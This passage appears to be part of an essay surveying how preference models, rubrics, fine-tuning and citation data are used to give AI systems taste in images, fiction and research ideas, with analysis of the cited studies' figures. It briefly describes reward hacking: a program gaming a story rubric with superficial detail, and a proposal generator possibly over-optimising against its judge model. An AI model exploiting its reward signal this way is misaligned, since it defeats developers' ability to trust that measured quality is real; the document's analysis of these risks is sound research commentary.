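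The team also tested whether the model could guide image generation. They had a language model write 20 variations of a request, generated a picture from each, and kept the request whose picture scored highest. They repeated this for up to five rounds. Six people whose ratings were in the training data then compared the results for 18 requests without knowing how the team had made them.

| How the team chose the picture | Elo rating |
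|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person judging | 1065 |
| PAMELA, for one of the other five people | 1038 |
| Original request, no search | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, another general model | 922 |

People would choose a picture made for them over the original about 57% of the time, and one made for somebody else about 54% of the time. Personal taste accounts for roughly half of this modest improvement, at least among these six people. HPSv3 predicted ratings better than the other general models in the same study, yet even this short search for a high HPSv3 score produced pictures that people liked less than those made with no search. Ma and colleagues had shown that people preferred pictures chosen using HPSv3 to those chosen using older reward models, but in that test they didn't compare them with pictures chosen without a reward model.

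Another approach aims to put each person's taste into words. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that takes a few of someone's past choices, writes down the criteria they seem to follow, and evaluates new pictures by those criteria. This turns an implicit value back into an explicit one that the person can read and correct. But even if the model predicts the person's choices well, the criteria may not be their real reasons, since different sets of criteria could fit the same few choices.

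General-purpose models that judge pictures don't represent everyone's taste equally either. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 19 models with ratings from 438 people. On how good a picture looked, the models often agreed most closely with university-educated women aged 22 to 25. Probably nobody chose that group on purpose, and a user who asks such a model for a score can't tell whose taste it resembles.

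A programmer who uses ratings doesn't have to state the value herself, but she has to decide whom to ask, how to word the question and what to do when people disagree. These decisions are easy to write down, but they can't be read from a score. Unlike Birkhoff's measure, the LAION-Aesthetics predictor has no terms that a critic can read, so Taylor and colleagues had to run it on some 330,000 works of art to find out what it scores highly. A score also doesn't show whether a picture is too unlike the rated ones for the prediction to be reliable. HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, about half of what a typical picture from a recent generator gets, which could mean either that the painting is bad or that the prediction is unreliable.

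## Literary quality, from written criteria to training on books

Birkhoff had to define order in terms of axes and angles before he could score a polygon, and developers of image models replaced definitions with ratings. Language models can instead apply criteria written in ordinary words. A programmer who wants stories with surprising endings can write that down and ask a model whether a story has one. Because the model has learned how people use "surprising", she doesn't have to reduce the word to features that a program can count, a reduction Sibley thought impossible for words such as "graceful". Her sentence encodes the criterion explicitly, but how the model applies it depends on what it has learned, which remains implicit.

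### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria in ordinary language for grading a piece of work. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a training signal for language models. Each of their rubrics has between 7 and 20 criteria, which a response either meets or fails. Another language model, the judge, checks the criteria one at a time, and the reward is

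reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a common fault, or pitfall, has a weight of 0.9. The model writes 16 responses to each request, the judge scores them all, and the scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, as in the training of the chess-puzzle program.

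For example, a programmer might write this invented rubric for a short story about a woman who clears out her late father's workshop.

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| She learns something new about her father | Essential | 1.0 |
| The story conveys her grief without stating it | Important | 0.7 |
| The ending depends on something earlier in the story | Important | 0.7 |
| The description of the tools would not fit just any workshop | Optional | 0.3 |
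| The story avoids stock phrases | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Suppose that in one story the daughter finds a half-built dolls' house with her name pencilled underneath. She sands the one edge her father left rough, then switches off the light. Two careful readers agree that the story meets the other four criteria, but they disagree about the criterion on grief. One passes it because nobody in the story mentions her feelings. The other fails it because finishing a dead parent's work is such a familiar sign of grief in fiction that it amounts to stating it. The reward is 1 if the judge passes the story on this criterion, and 2.9/3.6, or about 0.81, if it doesn't.

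Both readers understood the story and the rubric. The programmer could add a rule against overfamiliar gestures, but the judge would then have to identify them, and which gestures are overfamiliar depends on what else a reader has read. A program trained on this rubric could also exploit it, for instance by naming the manufacturer of every chisel to make the workshop sound specific.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall, but it makes part of the standard implicit again, because the judge weighs the criteria itself instead of using the weights the programmer chose.

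Their experiments concerned medicine and science, not fiction. In one, they trained a small model on about 3,500 medical requests and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for which doctors wrote rubrics. The rubrics in the table below use the single-mark version.

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, with no rubric | 23.9% |
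| Judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a language model, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by a language model, based on reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics by people | 34.8% |

HealthBench grades with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics. But a model trained on science rubrics also did up to 7% better (in relative terms) than one trained on marks without a rubric on a set of multiple-choice questions.

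The method will probably be harder to apply to fiction. In another experiment, using one list of general criteria, such as concision, for every request worked less well than using rubrics written for each request. Most lists of literary virtues are similarly general. To write specific rubrics, the language model relied on reference answers. Good answers to the same medical question must share much of their content, but good stories about a dead father's workshop need not have much in common, so a rubric based on one story would mostly reward others for resembling it.

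*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, argues that breaking quality into criteria makes it practical to check work that has no verifiable answer. The argument is more convincing for some criteria than others. A judge can look for stock phrases one by one, but deciding whether a story conveys grief is almost as hard as deciding whether it is good.

### Judges of fiction

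*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) measures how well automatic judges agree with people about stories. It uses pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to prompts. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. The team kept a pair only if the difference in votes was at least 25% and the winner was posted later, so that it could not have won by having more time to collect votes. Winners also tended to be longer, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This prevents a judge from scoring well just by picking the longer story.

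The test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 onwards. Fein and colleagues trained their own judges on 43,827 older pairs and compared those judges with general-purpose language models.

| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| Trained model that writes reasons before choosing | 72% |
| Trained model that only names its choice | 78% |
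| Trained Bradley–Terry preference model | 78% |

The general models worked from written instructions. Some instructions listed criteria such as imagery, tension and insight, and others asked which story Reddit users would prefer. Fein and colleagues used whichever version worked best for each family of models, so the results reflect both the model and its instructions. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

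A model trained to state its reasons before choosing predicted people's votes less accurately than one trained only to name its choice. The reasons used for training may simply have been bad, since GPT-4.1 wrote them after the fact to explain the votes.

Reddit votes are in some respects an odd proxy for literary quality. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while the losers tended to be dry or confusing. A judge trained on these votes might undervalue a quiet story. The voters are also disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, as the team acknowledges.

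The trained judge did much worse on stories by language models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their Bradley–Terry model to pick the best and worst of each 64. Crowd workers compared the two without knowing the scores. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's preferences matched the workers' no better than chance.

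This is a weak result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two stories from a forum. The language models in Mishra and colleagues' study had similar trouble with machine-written mathematics problems. The stories may have been too alike for anyone to rank reliably, or the judge may have learned to recognise differences between human writers that are rare between stories by the same program. Either way, a developer who used this judge to choose among a program's drafts would get only a small improvement.

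### Turning choices back into principles

A preference model can predict votes without producing a standard that people can read. Two methods try to recover such a standard from the votes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses constitutional AI, a technique in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, or constitution. The inverse method starts with the judgements and looks for a list that would reproduce them.

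1. A language model sees two texts and a person's choice between them, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. For each pair, the principle favours one of the texts or is irrelevant.
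5. The program discards principles that are rarely relevant or that are wrong more often than right. It ranks the rest by correct choices minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

A language model that has not seen the original choices judges pairs using the finished list. Its agreement with people's judgements measures how much the list conveys about their preferences.

As a basic check, Findeis and colleagues made up 30 pairs that followed three arbitrary rules, one of which was to prefer cats to dogs. GPT-3.5 matched 38% of the choices without principles and 87% with the recovered principles. They then used real choices between chatbot responses, deriving principles from 65 pairs and testing them on 65 others. They also repeated this experiment with every choice reversed, so that the worse response counted as the better.

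| Choices to reproduce | GPT-4o without principles | GPT-4o with principles |
|---|---|---|
| People's actual choices | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same choices reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The principles slightly lowered agreement on the actual choices. GPT-4o's judgments of chatbot responses already matched most people's, so a short list could only make them match less well. The 68.5% agreement is therefore poor evidence that the written principles convey the preference, since GPT-4o would have agreed with people most of the time without them.

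The reversed choices are a better test, because the model's own taste now gives the wrong answers. Someone who knew about the reversal could take GPT-4o's usual verdicts, swap them and be right 72.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The principles therefore recover

(66.4 − 50) / (72.3 − 50) = 74%

of the gain over guessing that GPT-4o's own taste makes possible. This is only a rough estimate of how much a short list can convey. One principle that tells the model to prefer bad responses could do much of the work, and a list that conveys "choose the worse one" need not say much about what makes a response bad.

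The tests in step 4 are essential. When Findeis and colleagues instead selected from the proposed principles at random, agreement on the reversed choices fell to 41%. A language model can easily generate a plausible reason for any choice, but many of those reasons fail on other pairs.

Even a principle that passes the test may not be a value anyone holds. Three of the six lists that the program derived from the actual choices included a preference for wordy or repetitive responses. In a larger set of votes on chatbots, choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched the voter's choice 57% of the time. Voters may have wanted thorough answers, which tend to be long, but they probably did not want padding. Findeis and colleagues warn that their principles only correlate with the choices and that others would fit too. An undesirable principle is still useful for inspecting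 a preference before training a program on it, because a reward model could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the texts instead of from proposed explanations. Their program converts both responses in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to describe this difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in a phrase, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strongly active. The team checks the phrase against 300 other pairs. Finally, they fit a formula that predicts people's choices from the features while allowing for the length of the responses.

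Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven collections of choices, mostly between chatbot responses, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer. They measured predictions by AUROC, as Gangloff did for theorems, where guessing scores 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. They report that the features achieved, on average, 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing. (Dividing one average gain by the other gives 65%.) The features also achieved 84% of the gain from the full lists of numbers that the autoencoder had compressed.

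The 67% is a share of what one reward model could predict, not of people's reasons or of everything that is predictable. If people cared about a quality the reward model could not detect, leaving it out would not lower the figure. The program also predicts choices from how active each feature is, and the phrase attached to the feature is only an approximate label. Someone who had just the 32 phrases would probably predict less accurately. Findeis and colleagues' test is stricter in this respect because its predictions have to be based on the words.

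Some evidence suggests that the phrases resemble people's real reasons. One collection includes short explanations people wrote for their choices, which the program never used. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the roughly four features active for that pair, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. People are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, so this shows only that the features agree with the reasons people gave.

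An accurate phrase can also mislead. In the same collection, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. The participants were penalising irrelevance, but the feature recorded only the topic. A program that treated the phrase as a general value would avoid sustainability even when someone asked about it.

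Readable features allow corrections that a reward model alone would not. On LMArena, a site where users vote between the answers of two chatbots, users' strongest preference was against refusals, including justified refusals of harmful requests. The team reversed up to 1,000 of the votes in which this feature was most active and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46% (guessing gives 25%), and its other abilities did not noticeably change.

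Neither study concerned fiction, and the recovered share could well be lower for stories. A preference for numbered lists is easy to state and easy for a program to check in any text. The same methods, run on the Reddit stories, might well recover "prefer a story with a twist", which would predict many votes. But bad stories have twists too, and the phrase would not help a program tell a good twist from a bad one.

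### Instructions compared with an author's books

A programmer who cannot describe an author's style can give a model the author's books instead, as Cope gave EMI the works of Bach. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared the two approaches in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Virginia Woolf. Three writers imitated each author.

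The writers' brief contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style written by doctoral students in English literature, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The account came from a real passage by the author, which the writers did not see. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 living authors, using a separate copy of the model for each author. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o summarise the content of each, and trained each copy to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left out the passages on which the test was based, and checked that the new passages did not copy sentences from the books.

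Two groups of readers compared a human passage with a machine passage without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online. Readers chose which passage was better written and which better captured the author's style. For the style question, they also saw the original passage.

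The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers choose the machine passage by the odds that they choose the human one. A ratio above 1 favours the machine. These ratios make preferences look larger than they are. If readers choose the machine passage with probability p, they choose the human one with probability 1 − p, so the ratio is

(p / (1 − p))²

For p = 0.74, this is (0.74/0.26)², or about 8.1. The table gives both the percentages and the odds ratios. The percentages for fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates, and those for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios using this formula.

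| Readers and question | Prompted: odds ratio | Prompted: machine chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | Fine-tuned: machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The experts clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models. Once the models were fine-tuned, the experts strongly preferred the models' imitation of the style and slightly preferred the models' writing. The last result is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. General readers already preferred the prompted models' writing to the human passages, and they liked the fine-tuned models' writing even more.

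A body of work therefore conveyed a style much better than a brief did, even though the brief included 20 excerpts of the author's work as well as a description. No model was given only the description, so it is unclear how much the description contributed. The conditions also differ because the prompted passages came from three models and covered all 50 authors. Comparing the same authors under both conditions reduces this problem. Fine-tuning raised the machine's share of choices on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 24, with median gains of 34 and 13 percentage points. These figures mostly reflect general readers, who cast seven of every eight votes on a fine-tuned passage.

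It is less clear what the books taught the models. The models may have absorbed each author's standards, or fine-tuning may have mainly removed the habits of a chatbot. A program that detects machine-written text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts tended to prefer prompted passages that the detector scored as less obviously artificial, and clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. Imitations were no better for authors with more published text, which is surprising if the model was learning fine points from the books. To help separate the explanations, researchers could train a model on one author and ask readers to judge the quality of its imitation of another. If quality improved just as much, the loss of bad habits would be the likelier cause.

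### Whose judgement, and of what

A preference model trained on the general readers' choices would have given high scores to the prompted prose that experts rejected. The general readers also agreed with one another much less than the experts did. On the quality of prompted passages, agreement was 0.08 among general readers and 0.41 among experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given how often each group chose the machine-written passage, two general readers would agree on about 55% of pairs and two experts on about 77%.

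This makes the trained LitBench judge look somewhat better. If two readers agree 55% of the time, and every pair of passages divides readers in the same proportion, they split about 66 to 34 on each pair. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would then match an individual reader only 66% of the time. The crowd workers in the LitBench experiment read different texts, but if they disagreed as much as these general readers did, the judge's 57% was not so far below the best possible result.

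The experts came from similar programmes and may have learned similar preferences there, so their greater agreement does not prove that their taste is better. Their preference for the fine-tuned models is more impressive because they were judging passages by their fellow students, which should have made them sympathetic to the human writing.

The passages were limited to 450 words, so readers could not judge much of what people value in fiction, such as whether a plot held together, a character changed convincingly or an ending depended on something earlier. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that a longer work must sustain the same voice and quality, and that people write novels piece by piece. They concede that the models could not then produce long narratives without human help. Their reply shows that a good novel needs good passages, but a model could write 200 good passages that do not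 belong together. Readers may also enjoy a mannerism for one page and be tired of it by the fiftieth.

Imitation is also an uncertain measure of quality. The writers had trained to develop their own voices but had to suppress them to imitate another author, so losing at this task does not mean that they write worse than the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task is more than pastiche, because choosing words, syntax and framing for new prose takes skill. They also asked about quality separately from style, without showing the original passage. But neither the writers nor the models had to find a subject, because the brief specified what happens in the passage, and a major author had already thought it worth writing about.

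The readers did not know which passages a machine had written. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that knowing might change the readers' preferences, as it changed some listeners' opinions of EMI's music. The experiment also could not test whether a model can produce a voice worth imitating. Woolf's early readers had no later Woolf novels to compare her with, and a model trained on the fiction they already admired would have been unlikely to write like her.

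## Judging research ideas by what scientists cite and pursue

Scientists cite some papers far more than others, and they spend years on some ideas while ignoring the rest. These choices leave a public record, much as upvotes do on Reddit. A programmer who cannot say what makes a research idea good can instead train a program to predict which ideas scientists will cite and pursue.

Researchers call the ability to choose good projects "research taste" or "scientific taste". *TastyBench* (2025) divides it into strategic taste, for choosing a problem, and tactical taste, for deciding how to approach it.

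### Citations as a measure of worth

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's worth as its expected number of citations. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the new citations it receives in each year after publication, and E stands for the expected value, then

worth = E[c₁] + E[c₂] + E[c₃] + …

with no end date. The formula is explicit, but people's reasons for citing one paper and not another remain implicit in their choices.

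In practice, the team could only count citations up to the present. Suppose one paper gets 50 citations in its first two years and none afterwards, while another gets 3 a year forever. The second is worth more by the definition, but the first would rank higher in the data until the seventeenth year, when the second's total overtakes it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss work whose influence comes late.

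From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they formed 720,341 pairs, each from the same subfield and about the same date. The more cited paper had to lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total, so a paper with 100 citations could be paired with one that had 70 but not one that had 75. About 83% of the pairs came from physics. They trained a language model to read the two titles, abstracts and dates, write out its reasoning, and predict which paper had more citations. The training used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

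The team tested the resulting model, Scientific Judge, on 1,000 new pairs with larger gaps in citations. They presented each pair in both orders and counted the model as correct only if it was right both times.

| Model | Computer science | Mathematics | Physics | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4% | 79.9% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| The same model after training | 83.5% | 89.7% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
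| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87.5% | 84.8% | 77.4% | 81.6% |

The trained model's overall lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much with 1,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4 did better in computer science. Still, training brought a fairly small model up to the level of a much stronger one. The trained model's accuracy was 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs. It was 81.4% on papers that appeared after the underlying model's release, which that model could not have memorised. Accuracy was lower in biology, at 70.6%.

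The main objection is that citations also reflect fame, fashion and the size of a field. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, argue that citations capture the visibility of authors and laboratories, journal prestige and network effects more than research quality. *TastyBench* used the speed at which papers collect citations, but also describes this measure as a probably flawed proxy.

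Tong and colleagues tried to control for some of these influences. Scientific Judge is not given authors' names, but a paper's subject matter might still reveal a famous group. The team therefore built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and appeared in the same quarter and subfield. For another 245 pairs, they required the titles and abstracts to be similar in meaning, which reduces the advantage of a popular topic. Training raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these sets, compared with 13 to 19 points on the main test. Authors and topics may therefore explain part of the gain on the main test, but probably not all of it.

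These controls are less effective at removing the influence of fashion. A professor can write about a popular technique and, in the same month, about one that nobody uses. Two abstracts can also be broadly similar even if only one mentions the popular technique. In an example that Tong and colleagues publish, the model's reasoning includes "citation momentum" alongside each paper's topic and practical relevance. It makes sense to use momentum to predict citations, but it is a poor reason to value an idea.

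### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to write proposals that the judge ranks highly. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited recent paper, it writes eight possible follow-ups, each with a title and abstract. A smaller version of Scientific Judge compares every proposal with the other seven. The reward is the fraction of comparisons a proposal wins, so five wins earn 5/7.

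GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro voted on which of two proposals would be the more cited paper. The majority chose the trained model's proposal over the untrained model's 81.5% of the time for 200 test papers and 83.0% of the time for 200 papers from later months. No scientist assessed the proposals, and nobody carried out the research.

The voters answered the same question, word for word, that had determined the reward. Anything that makes an abstract look important to a language model could raise both the reward and the votes, so the experiment cannot rule out over-optimisation. One of the team's comparisons adds to this concern, because the trained proposals still won 73.0% of the time when the team replaced Scientific Judge with an ordinary language model that had not learned from citation pairs. So 23 of the 31.5 points by which Scientific Thinker beat an even split required no learning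 from citations.

### Proposals compared with a community's next papers

A research community's later papers show which ideas its members thought worth their time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such papers with proposals by language models in four areas of AI research: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents built on six language models searched the literature in these areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The comparison papers were 11,566 that the same communities published between January and August 2026.

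The first comparison is between the works that proposals and papers cite. The overlap between two documents is the number of earlier works that both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If a proposal cites 20 works, a paper cites 30, and they share 10, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. A program finds the paper with the highest overlap for each proposal and the proposal with the highest overlap for each paper. It averages each set of overlaps, then combines the two averages.

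The second comparison concerns ideas. A language model summarises each abstract under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model checks under which headings a 2026 paper matches at least one of the five proposals most similar to it. Rarer matches count for more. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper under that heading. The weight is 1 if half the papers have a match and 5 if only one in 32 does.

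People in the same field seldom have the same idea either, so the team also scored the 2026 papers against one another. Averaged over the four areas, the papers scored about 19% for citations and 12% for ideas. The language models scored roughly 5% for citations and 2% for ideas, which is about 26% and 18% of the human level.

The human level is a demanding comparison, because a person publishing in August 2026 could have read papers from that March, while the agents had no papers from after 2025. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Most groups of proposals were also much smaller than the communities, but making some of them up to 17 times larger closed little of the gap.

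The agents matched people's problems and motivations far more often than their approaches and plans. For example, some language models consist of many specialised parts, which are slow to fetch when they are not already in fast memory. One 2026 paper retrained the component that selects the parts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent's proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need. The comparison does not show which method works better. The agents seem to share more of the community's strategic taste than its tactical taste.

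### Taste or conformity

The matching score would give no credit to an agent that had a better idea than anyone in the community. To find out whether the models' unmatched proposals included such ideas, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which. Half of each group had a counterpart in the other. Each document received two reviews, and the table gives average scores out of 100.

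| Documents | Feasibility | Expected success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers with a counterpart | 74 | 69 | 50 |
| 2026 papers without one | 76 | 72 | 49 |
| Proposals with a counterpart | 66 | 54 | 39 |
| Proposals without one | 61 | 47 | 38 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities. The scores for feasibility and expected success support this conclusion, but the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals differ by only about one point. The blinding was also imperfect, since reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers as machine-written. The papers reported work that people had already done and thought worth publishing, which probably raised their scores for expected success.

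Papers without a counterpart did about as well as the other papers, so departing from what others propose is not in itself a weakness. Comparing the six language models gives a stronger reason not to equate matching with taste. The middle column below is the average idea-matching score across the four areas when agents could read one another's proposals.

| Model | Idea matching | Reviewers' overall rating |
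|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |

The two rankings are almost exactly reversed. Each rating covers only 16 proposals, so small differences mean little, but Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas and wrote by far the worst proposals. Perhaps vague proposals match more papers. Idea matching measures how well a model anticipates a research community's ideas, so a developer who used it to choose the model with the best taste would have picked the wrong one.

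### Forecasting which idea will work

Experiments offer a standard that depends less on opinion. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) formed 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards, which rank machine-learning methods by their scores on a fixed test. Both methods in a pair had competed on the same test. A language model described each method from its paper, leaving out the results, names and dates. Given the two descriptions and the aim of the test, the program had to predict which method had scored higher.

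After training on these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explained its reasoning before answering reached 71.4%. The judges of fiction in LitBench also predicted better when they only named their choice.

The task is easier than judging a real proposal. The descriptions came from finished papers, whose authors had already dropped the variants that failed. Unpublished methods don't appear on a leaderboard, so the program mostly compares ideas that worked to some degree. The team also excluded near-ties by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations. A laboratory with a hundred untested ideas needs to know which will fail, and this experiment does not directly test whether the program can predict that.

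### Models as judges of research proposals

Much research has no leaderboard. AI safety research, for instance, often concerns the risks of systems nobody has built yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tested whether models could predict which safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, most of which it had derived from people's proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored Claude's proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

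Before these discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Overall agreement was 49% afterwards, but among judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident, it rose from 59% to 68%. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded choice 77% of the time.

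Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%. This is weak evidence of any ability, because if 19 models each guessed independently on 92 pairs, the luckiest would typically score about 60%. But luck is not the only plausible explanation, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when the team let it reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

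The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to the question a proposal was supposed to answer, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When the team hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

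The researchers disagreed with one another, so the standard leaves some judgements unsettled. The team traced 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, 17% to misreadings of the proposal, and 21% to different ways of valuing importance, tractability and novelty. Kuhn expected scientists to differ in how they value such things. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the models also had too few resources to form a considered opinion. More time would presumably have prevented some of the misreadings, but not the differences in values.

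Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs that people are likely to agree on. This made the test fairer, but it also removed most of the decisions on which a laboratory would want a second opinion.

Other tests use the judgements of reviewers and authors. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' scores for soundness. According to Zhong and colleagues, models asked to judge the proposals rated unsound ideas as sound. Trehan and Chopra asked eight models to choose between a next step that a paper's authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. They showed the models each pair in both orders, and the models chose the authors' suggestion both times for between 45.0% and 67.5% of the 80 pairs. Ten people who tried some of the pairs chose it 61.1% of the time,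 but they saw each pair in only one order.

In that test, a program that picked the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have matched the authors' choice 80% of the time, more often than any model did. Agreement with authors can therefore come from a cue unrelated to an idea's merit. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' choices as correct answers, and they describe consistent disagreement as a different preference rather than a mistake.

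### The taste of one researcher

When experts disagree because they value different things, a single score has to side with one of them. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn each researcher's preferences separately. Their program scores a proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone, but the weights can differ:

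preference for A over B = Σ wₖ(sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)) + adjustments

where sₖ is a proposal's score on criterion k and wₖ is the researcher's weight for it. The adjustments come from rules for particular circumstances. As with Kuhn's values for theories, two people can agree on every score and still choose differently.

The program starts with weights and rules for an average researcher, which it learns from the judgments of several language models with information about how the research turned out. It then adapts to a person using 15 of their choices. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made these 15 choices and 10 more for testing. On a measure that gives more weight to confident choices and requires the right answer in both orders of the options, the personal version scored 0.693 and the average version 0.680. The difference amounts to about one of the 70 test choices, so the experiment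 is only weak evidence that personalisation helped.

It does show that tastes differ. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so a single ranking of those proposals would be wrong for one of them every time. In a separate trial with 20 researchers from several fields, Fan and colleagues compared their personal rankings with those of a language model that had read each person's history. When the two rankings disagreed and the researcher engaged more with one of the competing proposals, that proposal was the personal ranking's choice 68% of the time. Engagement meant opening, refining or adopting a proposal, so this measures what attracts a researcher rather than whether the research succeeds.

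### Where the standards disagree

Citations, experimental results and expert opinion become available at different times, and each can favour an idea for reasons unrelated to its merit.

| Standard | When it is available | What can raise it without a better idea |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Years after publication | Fame, fashion, a large field |
| Experimental success | After someone has run the experiment | More computing power, a test that happens to suit the method |
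| Expert opinion | Before the work starts | Persuasive writing, assumptions the experts share |

A new dataset can collect thousands of citations without appearing on any leaderboard. A method can top a leaderboard by a margin too small for anyone to care about. A proposal about a future risk may impress every expert even though no experiment can yet test it.

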